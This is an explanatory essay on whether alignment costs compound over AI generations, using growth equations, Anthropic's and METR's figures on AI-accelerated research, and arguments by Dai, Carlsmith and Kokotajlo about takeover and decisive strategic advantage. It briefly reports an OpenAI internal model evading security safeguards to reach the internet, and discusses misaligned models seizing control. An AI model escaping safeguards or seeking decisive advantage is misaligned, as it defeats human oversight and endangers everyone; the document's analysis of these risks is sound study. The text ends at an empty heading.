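# Whether alignment costs compound across generations of AI models

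## Alignment costs that recur with every model generation

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, even when nobody is checking. This work makes a model later, more expensive or less capable when its developer tests it for longer, delays its deployment, or rejects a more capable design because people could not oversee it. The extra time, computing power or lost capability is the alignment cost, which many researchers call the alignment tax.

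Makers of most products bear such a cost once per product. A longer drug trial, for example, delays the sale of that drug but does little to slow the invention of the company's next one. AI has recently become different because developers use each finished model to help build the next. A generation is one cycle of building a model and using it to build its successor, and a lineage is a series of models linked in this way. A developer that takes on an alignment cost in one generation may therefore start the next one late, or with a weaker assistant, and then face the cost again. AI safety researchers disagree about whether the careful developer will fall further and further behind until nothing it does matters much, or whether the gap will settle at a size it can tolerate.

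### How a model helps to build its successor

A developer of large language models gathers and filters text, trains a network on it for weeks or months (pretraining), trains the result further on tasks and feedback, and tests it. The developer's own staff then start using the model in their research, often well before any customer sees it. Some of this work is routine. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, points out that AI companies have for years used models to write code for filtering data and to speed up the arithmetic on their chips (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

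By 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its own software, Tom's Hardware reported, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. An internal test in which each new model has to make training code run faster is more telling. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, then unreleased, reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026.

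These speedups don't mean that the models themselves improve eight or fifty times faster. As Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, researchers who set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to queue for a training run, and a batch of fast experiments may turn up nothing useful. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a rough estimate that if staff worked four times as fast, AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast.

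The closest outside look at the real figure comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, its researchers examined internal benchmark scores, training compute records and staffing data at Anthropic, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. In informal polls, staff estimated that their own work had sped up about twelvefold, which is a different measure from the pace of model improvement. Brinsa notes that METR treated the poll results as very loose evidence.

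The estimate is based partly on a composite benchmark score, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

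Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. "Twice as fast" is therefore a judgement based partly on unpublished evidence. If that estimate is right, and AI supplied 80% of the rise in speed from 1 to 2, a developer that lost that help would work at about 60% of its current speed. That is a large loss, so the quality of the assistant inherited from the last generation matters a good deal.

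In late 2026, people still ran each model generation, with very strong AI tools. Bot Mutiny reports that models could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training, though researchers at Anthropic described early signs of such contributions. It was hard to say exactly where Anthropic stood, even from inside the company. Its public report in August put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By the end of November, Anthropic said that it met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research.

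### What a careful developer pays

The simplest alignment cost is time. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained network and that a thief could copy. No incident prompted the decision, and the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

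Amodei also announced that for the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will keep it out of research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. Safety and security staff may use it from the start, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei described the 14-day wait as an experiment that may grow longer.

A fourteen-day wait can delay research by less than fourteen days, because researchers keep using the previous model in the meantime. The company loses only the new model's advantage over the old one. If the new model made research 10% faster, a two-week wait would set the work back by little more than a day. It is harder to estimate how much of that loss, or of the six weeks, carries over to later generations, though forecasters have tried to simulate it.

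Extra testing can also delay a model's release after training has finished. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. Such a pause mainly costs revenue, since the company's own researchers may still have access to the model.

Alignment also takes people and computing power. Constantin writes that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers and researchers from capability work to safety and security over the preceding months, and was now reassigning more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capability leads. The share of Anthropic's computing power that goes to safety is not public. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had planned to check how the company split its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part of the exercise midway, before METR had reached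 any conclusion.

Alignment can also make a model less capable, a loss that doesn't show up in schedules or staffing. A developer may withhold training data, such as papers on making pathogens more dangerous or descriptions of safety tests that a model could learn to recognise and game, which leaves gaps in the model's knowledge. A developer may also abandon a design. For example, a network that reasoned in strings of numbers instead of readable sentences might be more capable for the same computing power, but overseers would lose the written reasoning that they now search for signs of trouble. These losses are hard to measure because the developer never trains the more capable model and so has nothing to compare with.

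Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait than the one Anthropic has adopted before anyone may use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. He proposes 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend substantially. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference between the two waits to commercial pressure. Häggström, a mathematician who wants the companies to stop outright, is harsher, objecting that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same.

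A waiting period that binds every frontier developer slows them all without necessarily widening the gaps between them, but one adopted by a single company only puts that company at a disadvantage. In November 2026, Anthropic was willing to wait roughly 14 days on its own, and 60 to 90 days if other developers did the same.

A lab's real competitors also bear alignment costs. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) also reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged the competitive cost of slowing down.

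### Whether the gap grows or stops

The theoretical question requires a more controlled comparison than Anthropic and OpenAI provide. It concerns two developers that are identical except that one, the careful developer, incurs an alignment cost in every generation, while the other, the less careful rival, never does. The question is whether, over many generations, the gap between them grows without limit or levels off.

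A gap that grows without limit can still grow slowly. Häggström supposes that six more generations separate today's models from a point of no return, and multiplies by the 14-day wait to get 84 days. He was calculating how much time the wait buys humanity, which he found pitiful, but the same sum gives the gap between a careful developer and a rival that skips the wait, provided that each wait delays the developer by a full 14 days and nothing makes up for it later. On those assumptions, the careful developer falls another two weeks behind with every generation. The gap grows faster if each delay also slows the work that follows it, and it may stop growing if the careful developer can learn from what the rival has already shown to work.

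Whether alignment costs compound matters because one of the main hopes for controlling very capable AI depends on a chain of models. People may not be able to judge the work of a system much more capable than they are, but they might align a model only slightly ahead of them, have that model help align the next, and so on. There is some evidence that models can do useful alignment work. According to the economics blog Noahpinion, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement in performance on an open problem in AI safety, while two human researchers achieved 23% in a similar time of five to seven days. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, since today's models are worth studying in a way that those of 2023 were not.

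Relying on each model to align its successor can fail if one model passes hidden faults to the next. Even if every model in a careful developer's lineage is well aligned and aligns its successor well, this may not protect anyone from a rival's models. Those models, aligned badly or not at all, could pull so far ahead that they run the economy's important systems and can defeat any defence the careful developer's models put up.

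A developer that falls behind loses influence. Anthropic's strategy depends on other companies copying its safety practices, and Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company can do more to raise others' standards when it leads, though it still has some effect when it trails. He also says that Anthropic has at times given up substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Earlier that year, according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic argued that a halt by one company would only change who leads. A six-week delay is much milder than a halt, and whether the same objection applies depends on how such delays add up.

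### Capability ratio and time lag

There are two ways to measure how far a careful developer is behind a rival. The capability ratio is the careful developer's current capability divided by the rival's current capability. The time lag is how long ago the rival reached the careful developer's current capability.

In a hypothetical race, a rival doubles its capability with each six-month generation, while a careful developer takes 10% longer, or 6.6 months, for the same doubling. The careful developer finishes its first generation 18 days late, a delay slightly longer than Anthropic's wait, and at that moment has 93% of the rival's capability. By month 66 it has completed ten generations and multiplied its starting capability by 1,024, while the rival has completed eleven and multiplied its own by 2,048. The careful developer now has half the rival's capability and is six months behind, since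 the rival reached 1,024 in month 60.

Suppose alignment work stops slowing the careful developer, which from then on follows the rival's exact path six months later. If progress speeds up so that the rival doubles every three months, the ratio of the careful developer's level to the rival's falls to a quarter. At one doubling a month, it falls to one sixty-fourth. If progress slows to one doubling a year, the ratio rises to 71%. The ratio can therefore suggest that the careful developer is falling behind or catching up even though the lag is six months in every case.

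The two measures also suit different concerns. The ratio matters when the two lineages compete directly, for example when the rival's models attack computer networks that the careful developer's models defend. The lag matters when the concern is how long the world must manage between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and the arrival of an aligned model that also has it. The lag is also more practical because it is measured in days, while a ratio needs a unit of capability, and nobody has agreed on one. Doubling a score on a composite benchmark does not make a model twice as capable in any sense that a customer or an attacker would recognise.

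## How a repeated cost adds up under different kinds of growth

How far a careful developer falls behind a rival depends on whether later generations inherit its costs, and on how much a more capable model speeds up work on its successor. To make the reasons easier to see, this section assumes that the two developers start at the same level, own the same chips and learn nothing from each other. Real developers do learn from each other, which changes the answer a good deal, but the effect is hard to judge without knowing what would happen otherwise. The equations come from growth economics. The costs in the examples (a 5% loss, a 10% delay, a sixty-day stop) are round numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured them.

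### Level costs and rate costs

Economists have long distinguished changes in how rich a country is from changes in how fast it grows. In the older, neoclassical models, a lasting improvement in an economy has only a "level effect" (Jones 2002). Growth speeds up for a while and then returns to its old rate, leaving income permanently higher than it would have been. In many endogenous growth models, where growth comes from choices made inside the economy, the same improvement raises the growth rate permanently. The two effects on income are hard to tell apart in the first few years, but the gap between them is enormous after a century.

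Alignment costs divide the same way. A level cost makes the current model less capable or more expensive but does not change the next generation's starting point. A rate cost slows the development of later generations or gives them a weaker starting point.

Suppose a developer puts filters on its public model that make it 5% less capable, while its own researchers go on using the unfiltered version. The next model is as good as it would have been without them, and then gets filters of its own. In every generation, the public model has 95% of the rival's capability. If capability doubles every six months, a 5% gain takes about two weeks, so the public model stays about two weeks behind.

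Now suppose the 5% is missing from the model itself, perhaps because the developer left out some training data, and each successor starts from that lower level and loses another 5%. After n generations the careful developer has 0.95^n of the rival's capability, which is 0.90 after two generations, 0.60 after ten and 0.36 after twenty. It drops below half in the fourteenth generation. The time lag grows by about two weeks per generation, to 4.4 months after ten and 8.9 months after twenty.

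This decline continues towards zero only if each generation inherits the whole loss. If engineers find other ways to teach the model what it missed, so that half of any inherited shortfall disappears with each generation, the total shortfall in steps of 5% is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on. That sum approaches two steps, and the ratio settles at 0.95², or about 0.90. If nine tenths of the shortfall survives each time, the sum approaches ten steps and the ratio settles at about 0.60. In general, when a share h below 1 survives, the ratio settles at 0.95^(1/(1−h)), so successors that inherit nearly all of a loss can still end up far behind.

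The effect of an alignment cost also depends on the kind of growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones consider a one-off rise in the share of research tasks that machines can do, while people remain essential for the rest. If the pace of discovery rises less than proportionally with existing knowledge, the change raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. If the pace rises proportionally, the change permanently speeds up growth. Sorting alignment costs into those that affect the level of technology and those that affect its growth rate therefore requires some view of how AI research grows.

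### Ten per cent longer every time

In the running example the cost is time, since the careful developer needs 6.6 months for each doubling that takes the rival six. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) starts from METR figures showing a similar pace to the rival's. From 2019 to 2025, the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate doubled every seven months, though task length is only one way to measure capability.

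After 60 months, the rival has completed 10 generations and the careful developer 9.09. The ratio is 2^(9.09−10), or about 0.53. The rival reached 9.09 generations at month 54.5, so the careful developer is about 5.5 months behind. After 120 months, the rival has completed 20 generations and the careful developer 18.18, so the ratio is about 0.28 and the lag is 10.9 months.

The careful developer gives up a share q of its speed. Taking 10% longer means working at 1/1.1, or 90.9%, of the rival's speed, so q is 0.091. After t months the careful developer has done what the rival did in (1−q)t months, so its lag is qt months, or 9.1% of the elapsed time. The ratio is 2^(−qt/6), which halves every 66 months. The same slowdown therefore produces a lag that grows linearly and a ratio that shrinks exponentially.

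Measuring the gap in fractions of a generation assumes that capability rises smoothly between releases. If only finished models count, each developer advances in steps, and the careful developer's steps fall further and further behind the rival's. The careful developer finishes its ninth model at month 59.4 and the rival finishes its tenth at month 60, so for 18 days each has nine. From month 60 on, the rival always has at least one more finished model, and from month 126 on, at least two more.

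The ratio also depends on the scale. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses chess as an example. Elo ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so chess programs whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly have improved exponentially on the basic measure. If a benchmark counted doublings in the running example, the careful developer would score 9.09 against the rival's 10 after five years and 18.18 against 20 after ten. Its score would always be 91% of the rival's, so it could truthfully report that the relative gap was not growing. The lag is the same on either scale.

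### When better models speed up research

The running example fixes the doubling time in advance. If more capable models make research faster, doublings may come closer together, and if the remaining problems are harder, they may spread out. One equation covers both possibilities:

dA/dt = gA^(1+b)

Here A is capability, which starts at 1; dA/dt is how fast it rises; g is the initial growth rate; and b is the strength of the feedback. Aghion and colleagues use an equation of this form for an AI that works on improving itself, and Ord writes the whole exponent as r.

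The value of b depends on two opposing forces, which *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues) describes as the drag of diminishing returns and the push of recursive self-improvement. Ord shows how they combine when AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips and A stands for efficiency. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ, where λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. But the easier ideas have already been found, which divides the growth rate by 2^β, so b = λ − β.

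New ideas can very quickly become harder to find. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) reports that, after about forty years, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as much research effort as it had in the early 1970s. For AI research, estimates fall on both sides of b = 0. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), 49% of the simulations meet the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, while a rough calibration in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) does not yet meet it.

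Suppose the careful developer works at (1−q) times the rival's speed at every level of capability. Each small gain then takes it 1/(1−q) times as long, which is 1.1 times when q is 0.091. Adding up these times, as Ord does to find when an AI reaches a given level, multiplies every date by the same factor. If the rival reaches some level in month 20, the careful developer reaches it in month 22, so the lag is still 9.1% of elapsed time. This holds for every value of b, and would hold for a more complicated equation if speed depended only on capability.

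If b is zero, growth is exponential and the ratio falls as exp(−qgt), as in the running example, where g is about 11.6% a month. Cunningham and colleagues call this case a knife-edge because any other value of b eventually slows growth or speeds it up.

If b is negative, growth slows. With b = −0.5, a rival that quadruples its capability grows at half its former rate. After five years it has 20 times its starting capability, where steady doubling would have given it 1,024 times, and the next doubling will take it 32 months. The careful developer is a little less capable and so faces slightly easier problems. The ratio stops falling once this advantage makes up for working 9.1% more slowly, which happens when the two developers' growth rates are equal:

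(1−q) × (careful developer's capability)^b = (rival's capability)^b

Rearranging gives a ratio of (1−q)^(1/|b|), or 0.83 when b is −0.5. The ratio is 0.86 after five years and 0.85 after ten, so most of the loss comes early. The lag keeps growing, reaching 10.9 months after ten years, because both developers are progressing slowly by then.

Even when the ratio settles, it can settle at a low value. With b = −0.1, the same formula gives 0.39. With b = −0.01, it gives less than a ten-thousandth, though the race would have to last an extremely long time to reach that value. Over any period that matters to a developer, a slightly negative b is hard to distinguish from zero.

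If b is positive, growth accelerates, and in the equation capability becomes infinite after 1/(bg) months. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The equation would stop describing reality before that point, but it may still fit a large part of the growth leading up to it. If the rival starts at the running example's pace and b is 0.36, the rival's capability becomes infinite in the equation at month 24 and the careful developer's at month 26.4, a delay of 2.4 months.

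The ratio falls much faster. At month 12 the rival has 6.8 times its starting capability and the careful developer has 5.4 times, a ratio of 0.79. The ratio drops to 0.51 at month 18 and 0.15 at month 22, when the rival has about 980 times its starting capability and the careful developer has about 144 times. The careful developer is then only two months behind, because the rival was at 144 times in month 20. People who disagree about whether costs compound may accept all these numbers and differ only on whether two months is long enough for the rival's models to do something irreversible.

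A one-time cost can also have this effect. If the careful developer stops work once, for six weeks, and then follows the rival's path at full speed, the ratio still falls to 0.23 by month 22 when b is 0.36. So when growth is accelerating, a ratio that falls towards zero is poor evidence that costs are accumulating.

### When computing power keeps growing

So far, we have assumed that each developer has a fixed stock of chips. In practice, the stock grows fast. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes it doubles every six months, about as fast as the computing power used to train machine-learning models has grown since the early 2010s. This growth greatly affects the lag.

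If each level of capability requires a fixed total of research effort, the careful developer's lag depends on how far its total falls behind the rival's. It gets 9.1% less done than the rival in every period, so its total is always 9.1% smaller, and its lag is the time the rival took to accumulate the last 9.1%. When effort per month is constant, the lag is 9.1% of the time since the race began. But if effort doubles every six months along with the chips, most of the total is recent, so the lag levels off at 25 days, whatever the value of b.

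The limit on the lag depends on how much extra chips speed up research. In Gan's scenario, quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles its speed, so research effort doubles once a year and the lag levels off at 50 days. In general, the limit is ln(1/(1−q)) divided by the growth rate of research effort.

The ratio also settles if b is negative, because the extra effort goes into harder ideas and progress over twenty-five days stays constant. If b is zero or positive, growth keeps accelerating and the ratio still falls towards zero.

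Growth economists have studied the negative case most. In Jones's semi-endogenous model, a country's long-run growth rate depends on how fast its number of researchers grows and how quickly ideas get harder to find. A country that always puts a smaller share of its people into research has a lower level of technology but grows just as fast. Whitfill and colleagues apply the same equation to AI, replacing researchers with computing power for experiments. They estimate that the gap between the pace of progress and its long-run value takes months to halve.

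A rival's past growth can't show how far behind a careful developer will fall, because different causes can produce the same growth. A rival may double its capability every six months because each model helps build the next in exact proportion (b = 0), or because a growing supply of chips makes up for ideas getting harder to find. In the second case, if β and λ are both 1 and the models contribute nothing to research, doubling the chips every six months doubles capability every six months. After five years, the careful developer is 5.5 months behind in the first case (a ratio of 0.53) and 25 days behind in the second (a ratio of 0.91). Whitfill and colleagues find that computing power and task length both grew at steady rates over the years they study, which fits the second explanation, but they assume that AI labour does not drive algorithmic progress.

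A single delay also matters less when computing power is growing. In Gan's scenario, a lab at full speed puts half of its computing power into capability research. Its computing power quadruples in a year, so a lab that starts a year late can follow the same path using only an eighth of its computing power. This frees three eighths for safety work or anything else. If the late lab still put half into capability research, it would move through each stage faster than the first lab did and, on Gan's numbers, finish about five months behind rather than twelve.

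### A wait of fixed length

A 10% delay is 18 days when a generation takes six months, and three days when a generation takes 30 days. The careful developer can keep its delay at 10% only if alignment work speeds up as much as everything else. Some of that work may speed up, such as tests that AI agents can run, but any step whose length in days is set by a rule will not.

The shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require is sixty days. If only the careful developer waited that long in each generation, and stopped all its research while waiting, a generation that normally takes about 180 days would take about 240, or 33% longer. A 30-day generation would take 90 days, or 200% longer. In general, a developer that adds a wait of w days to a generation of T days works at T/(T+w) of its rival's speed.

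After 360 days of 180-day generations, the rival has completed two generations and the careful developer one and a half, so the careful developer has 0.71 times the rival's capability and is 90 days behind. If generations take 30 days and the rule still adds 60 days to each of the careful developer's, the rival completes twelve in 360 days and the careful developer four. If each generation still doubles capability, the ratio falls to 1/256, or 0.004, and the lag grows to 240 days.

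Time per generation is central to Ord's account of intelligence explosions. One of his examples is a toy model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI researchers run on the chips they design, so each doubling of chip speed halves the time to the next. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months, so infinitely many fit into four years. A careful developer that takes 10% longer over each doubling reaches the same point after 4.4 years.

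A developer that stops for sixty days after each doubling completes only three doublings by the end of the fourth year, so it has eight times its starting capability when the rival's capability becomes infinite. Its own capability never becomes infinite, because it can complete at most one doubling every sixty days. This follows from Ord's general result that growth cannot become infinite in finite time if generations have a minimum length, however much each one adds.

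The rival's generation time will have a minimum too. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, since some steps, such as training a large network or developing a new way to make chips, always take time. The fractional cost of a fixed wait therefore stops rising once the rival's generations stop getting shorter. For a 60-day wait, it peaks at 200% if the minimum is 30 days and at 2,000% if the minimum is three days.

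### The cases side by side

In the table, capability doubles every six months at the start unless a row gives a different pace. The three rows with a value of b assume a fixed stock of chips.

| Cost to the careful developer | Kind of growth | Capability ratio | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% loss that successors do not inherit | Steady doubling | 0.95 throughout | About two weeks throughout |
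| 5% loss that successors inherit in full | Steady doubling | 0.60 after ten generations, 0.36 after twenty | 4.4 months, then 8.9 |
| 5% loss, half of which survives into each successor | Steady doubling | Settles at 0.90 | Settles at about four weeks |
| 10% longer per generation | Exponential (b = 0) | 0.53 after five years, 0.28 after ten | 5.5 months, then 10.9 |
| 10% longer at each level of capability | Slowing (b = −0.5) | 0.86 after five years, 0.85 after ten; settles at 0.83 | 5.5 months, then 10.9 |
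| 10% longer at each level of capability | Accelerating (b = 0.36) | 0.79 at month 12, 0.15 at month 22; falls to zero | 1.1 months, then 2.0; at most 2.4 |
| 9.1% less research done in each period | Chips double every six months; λ = β = 1, with no help from AI | Settles at 0.91 | Settles at 25 days |
| 60-day full stop per generation | 180-day generations, each a doubling | 0.71 after 360 days | 90 days |
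| 60-day full stop per generation | 30-day generations, each a doubling | 0.004 after 360 days | 240 days |

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The largest omission from these examples is that the follower learns from the leader. In the scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), this supplies most of the follower's early progress. The examples also assume that the rival never slows down for its own reasons. And in practice, work rarely stops completely during a wait. During Anthropic's 14 days, for example, researchers can keep working with the previous model.

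Holding b constant is convenient but unrealistic. Cunningham and colleagues expect that feedback may weaken as research runs short of people, data or chips for experiments, so growth could accelerate for a time and then slow. Ord describes a path on which AI progress speeds up, continues at a fast exponential rate and then levels off near a ceiling. On this path, the ratio would fall sharply and then recover because the careful developer would eventually reach the same ceiling, though the recovery might come too late to matter.

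The delay may also change between generations. If the careful developer's delay halves with each generation, from 18 days to nine to four and a half, the total never exceeds 36 days. If it declines more slowly, to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the original 18 days, the total grows without limit but reaches only about 65 days after twenty generations. Alignment work that makes models more reliable research assistants could also recover some of the time it takes.

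A financial effect works in the opposite direction. The 25-day limit on the lag assumes that both developers' chip stocks grow at the same rate, but a developer with a weaker or later model may earn less and buy fewer chips. If its stock then grows more slowly than the rival's, year after year, the lag no longer has a limit. Lost revenue can therefore turn a level cost into a rate cost, even if that cost doesn't affect the research models.

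A developer that requires itself to wait sixty days after every generation has a reason to build fewer generations, with a larger jump in each. It would spend less time waiting but lose the help of the intermediate models. Its overseers would also have to judge a bigger change each time, although the wait was presumably meant to make oversight easier.

Finally, capability is a single number in all these equations, but research depends on more than one thing. Tadepalli separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from its efficiency, the amount of research it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. In his model, long-run acceleration depends on whichever has the lower returns, which was efficiency in 80% of his simulations. If he is right, the same percentage loss could matter more for one than for the other. A developer that left some data out of training might lose a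 few tasks but little long-run speed. One that gave up a more efficient design because people could not follow its reasoning would lose efficiency, the factor more likely to limit long-run acceleration.

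## The case that a careful developer falls out of reach

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI alignment for many years, made an early version of the pessimistic case. Dai thinks efficient aligned AIs are almost certainly possible, so he doubts anyone will prove that alignment must make an AI less efficient. He still expects aligned AIs to take more time and resources to build, for many messy reasons. An AI that serves complicated human values is more complicated than one with a simple goal, so it takes more work to design, program and maintain. An aligned AI is also harder to secure. If it defers to a human controller, an attacker can try to deceive the controller, while an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips doesn't have this weakness.

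These costs return with every new version, because each improvement might damage the AI's alignment with values that nobody can fully write down. Dai's *A general model of safety-oriented AI development* describes a team of people and AIs that builds a new AI, adds it to the team and repeats the process until the technology matures. The team remains safe if it starts with the right safety properties and preserves them in every round. One reader objected that such properties will be loosely defined and tend to drift over many rounds. Dai agreed that it may be impossible to find a property that is both good enough and provable.

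If every generation had a 1% chance of losing its alignment unnoticed, the chance of at least one loss over twenty generations would be 18%. To keep that overall chance at 1%, the developer would have to reduce the chance per generation to about 0.05%, which would presumably take much more testing. A developer that plans many generations therefore has a reason, which its less careful rival lacks, to spend more on each one.

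Dai also expects trouble from other developers' discoveries. Rivals may adopt a new kind of component that makes their AIs more capable but that the careful developer doesn't know how to control. The careful developer would then have to do without it or stop to work out how to control it. Nobody can plan for this setback, since it depends on what the rivals find.

### How a small gap could feed itself

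In the best-known feedback loop, a developer uses its AIs to speed up its own AI research. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors, describes a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain focuses on AIs that can do AI research, and it speeds up as it automates more of its own work. The growth equations in the previous section include this loop but leave out the advantages that a leader gains through money and people.

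Kokotajlo listed several of these advantages in 2021. A project known to be ahead attracts staff and investment more easily. If more people use its product, it collects more data for improving it. A large company with a technological lead can also lobby for regulations that make it harder for others to enter the market.

These feedbacks could make an inherited loss grow. In the earlier example, each generation lost 5% of its capability, and a share h of any inherited shortfall survived into the next. The ratio of the careful developer's capability to the rival's settled when h was below 1. If a weaker model also means less revenue and fewer chips, h could exceed 1. With h at 1.2, the careful developer has 26% of the rival's capability after ten generations, compared with 60% when h is exactly 1. After twenty generations with h at 1.2, it has less than a ten-thousandth.

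With h above 1, abandoning caution later wouldn't close the gap. A developer that lost 5% once and had no alignment costs after that would have 14% of its rival's capability twenty generations later. This is the strongest sense in which costs could compound, and it depends entirely on h, which nobody has measured. Kokotajlo himself said that whether a leader would keep its lead is a messy question. Some investors and customers may prefer a careful developer, which would lower h.

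### Whether caution is itself a handicap

Better research might eventually make alignment easy, but a careful developer could still be at a disadvantage. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), distinguishes the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue good goals from the disadvantages of the goals themselves. An AI that refuses to lie or steal gives up some ways of winning, even if its developers could easily train it to refuse.

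Carlsmith also separates two kinds of harmful competition. In the first, such as an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so they have a reason to make a deal. In the second, some competitors may have an advantage because of what they value. Carlsmith's extreme example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Locusts spreading through space might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy, even just to make paperclips, would refuse that trade. They couldn't negotiate with the locusts, because the locusts have no wish to slow down.

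Some of Carlsmith's milder examples apply to AI companies, though his locusts do not. An agent that doesn't care what its successors value doesn't have to spend resources keeping their values from drifting, as a careful developer does in every generation. Agents that reflect less may also expand faster, even when they make mistakes by their own standards. A side that must protect fragile human bodies has a weakness that its opponent may lack.

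Selection can favour the less careful developer even if nobody changes their mind. In the running example, the careful developer begins with half of the two developers' combined capability. Its share falls to 35% after five years and 22% after ten, only because it takes 10% longer over each generation. If customers, investors or governments distribute power according to capability, the careful developer's share of power will shrink too.

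Carlsmith's talk is about the very long run, so it is weak evidence about a race between a few companies over a few years. He also doubts that competitors can be ranked on a single scale, since A may beat B and B may beat C while C beats A. One reader put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80%, in which case slower civilisations could keep most of what they had. Defence might also have the advantage in computer networks or between countries, and then a careful developer could fall well behind without losing everything.

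### How large a lead would be decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources so large that its holder could take over the world. The holder may choose not to, or may try and fail. The danger for a careful developer is that a less careful rival, or that rival's misaligned models, will gain this advantage first.

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project or one AI could become able to take over the world even if AI improved gradually. People who thought this very unlikely expected many projects to advance together, with the leader only slightly ahead and the others able to combine against it. For the sake of argument, Kokotajlo accepted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100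 times the speed, but still thought there was at least a 30% chance that one project or one AI would gain that ability.

The argument begins with military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships made those steamships obsolete too. Kokotajlo believes that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. No country had a 30-year lead over its rivals, but faster progress would reduce the lead required. If technology advanced ten times as fast, three years would bring as much change as 30 years once did. At a hundred times the speed, that much change would take less than four months.

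Critics replied that one project could get so far ahead only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which each project can publish or hoard its discoveries, and can use both its own hoard and everything published. A leader that hoards its discoveries can therefore use the world's published research without sharing its own, and can stay ahead even though others make far more discoveries in total.

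The leader would have to keep its secrets for several years. Kokotajlo argued that leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much as research, because they depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. Britain failed to stop its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but a whole economy leaks far more than one company does. The leader also would not have to sell its discoveries immediately. In 2019, the AI company DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept funding it.

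Kokotajlo also described how this might happen. The leading companies become secretive, and leaks, spying and sales cut the front-runner's lead from one year to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, which appears to be a slip, since 10 to 100 times six months is 5 to 50 years. By his own standard of 30 years, a six-month lead is enough only if progress is at least 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution.

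### Kokotajlo's correction

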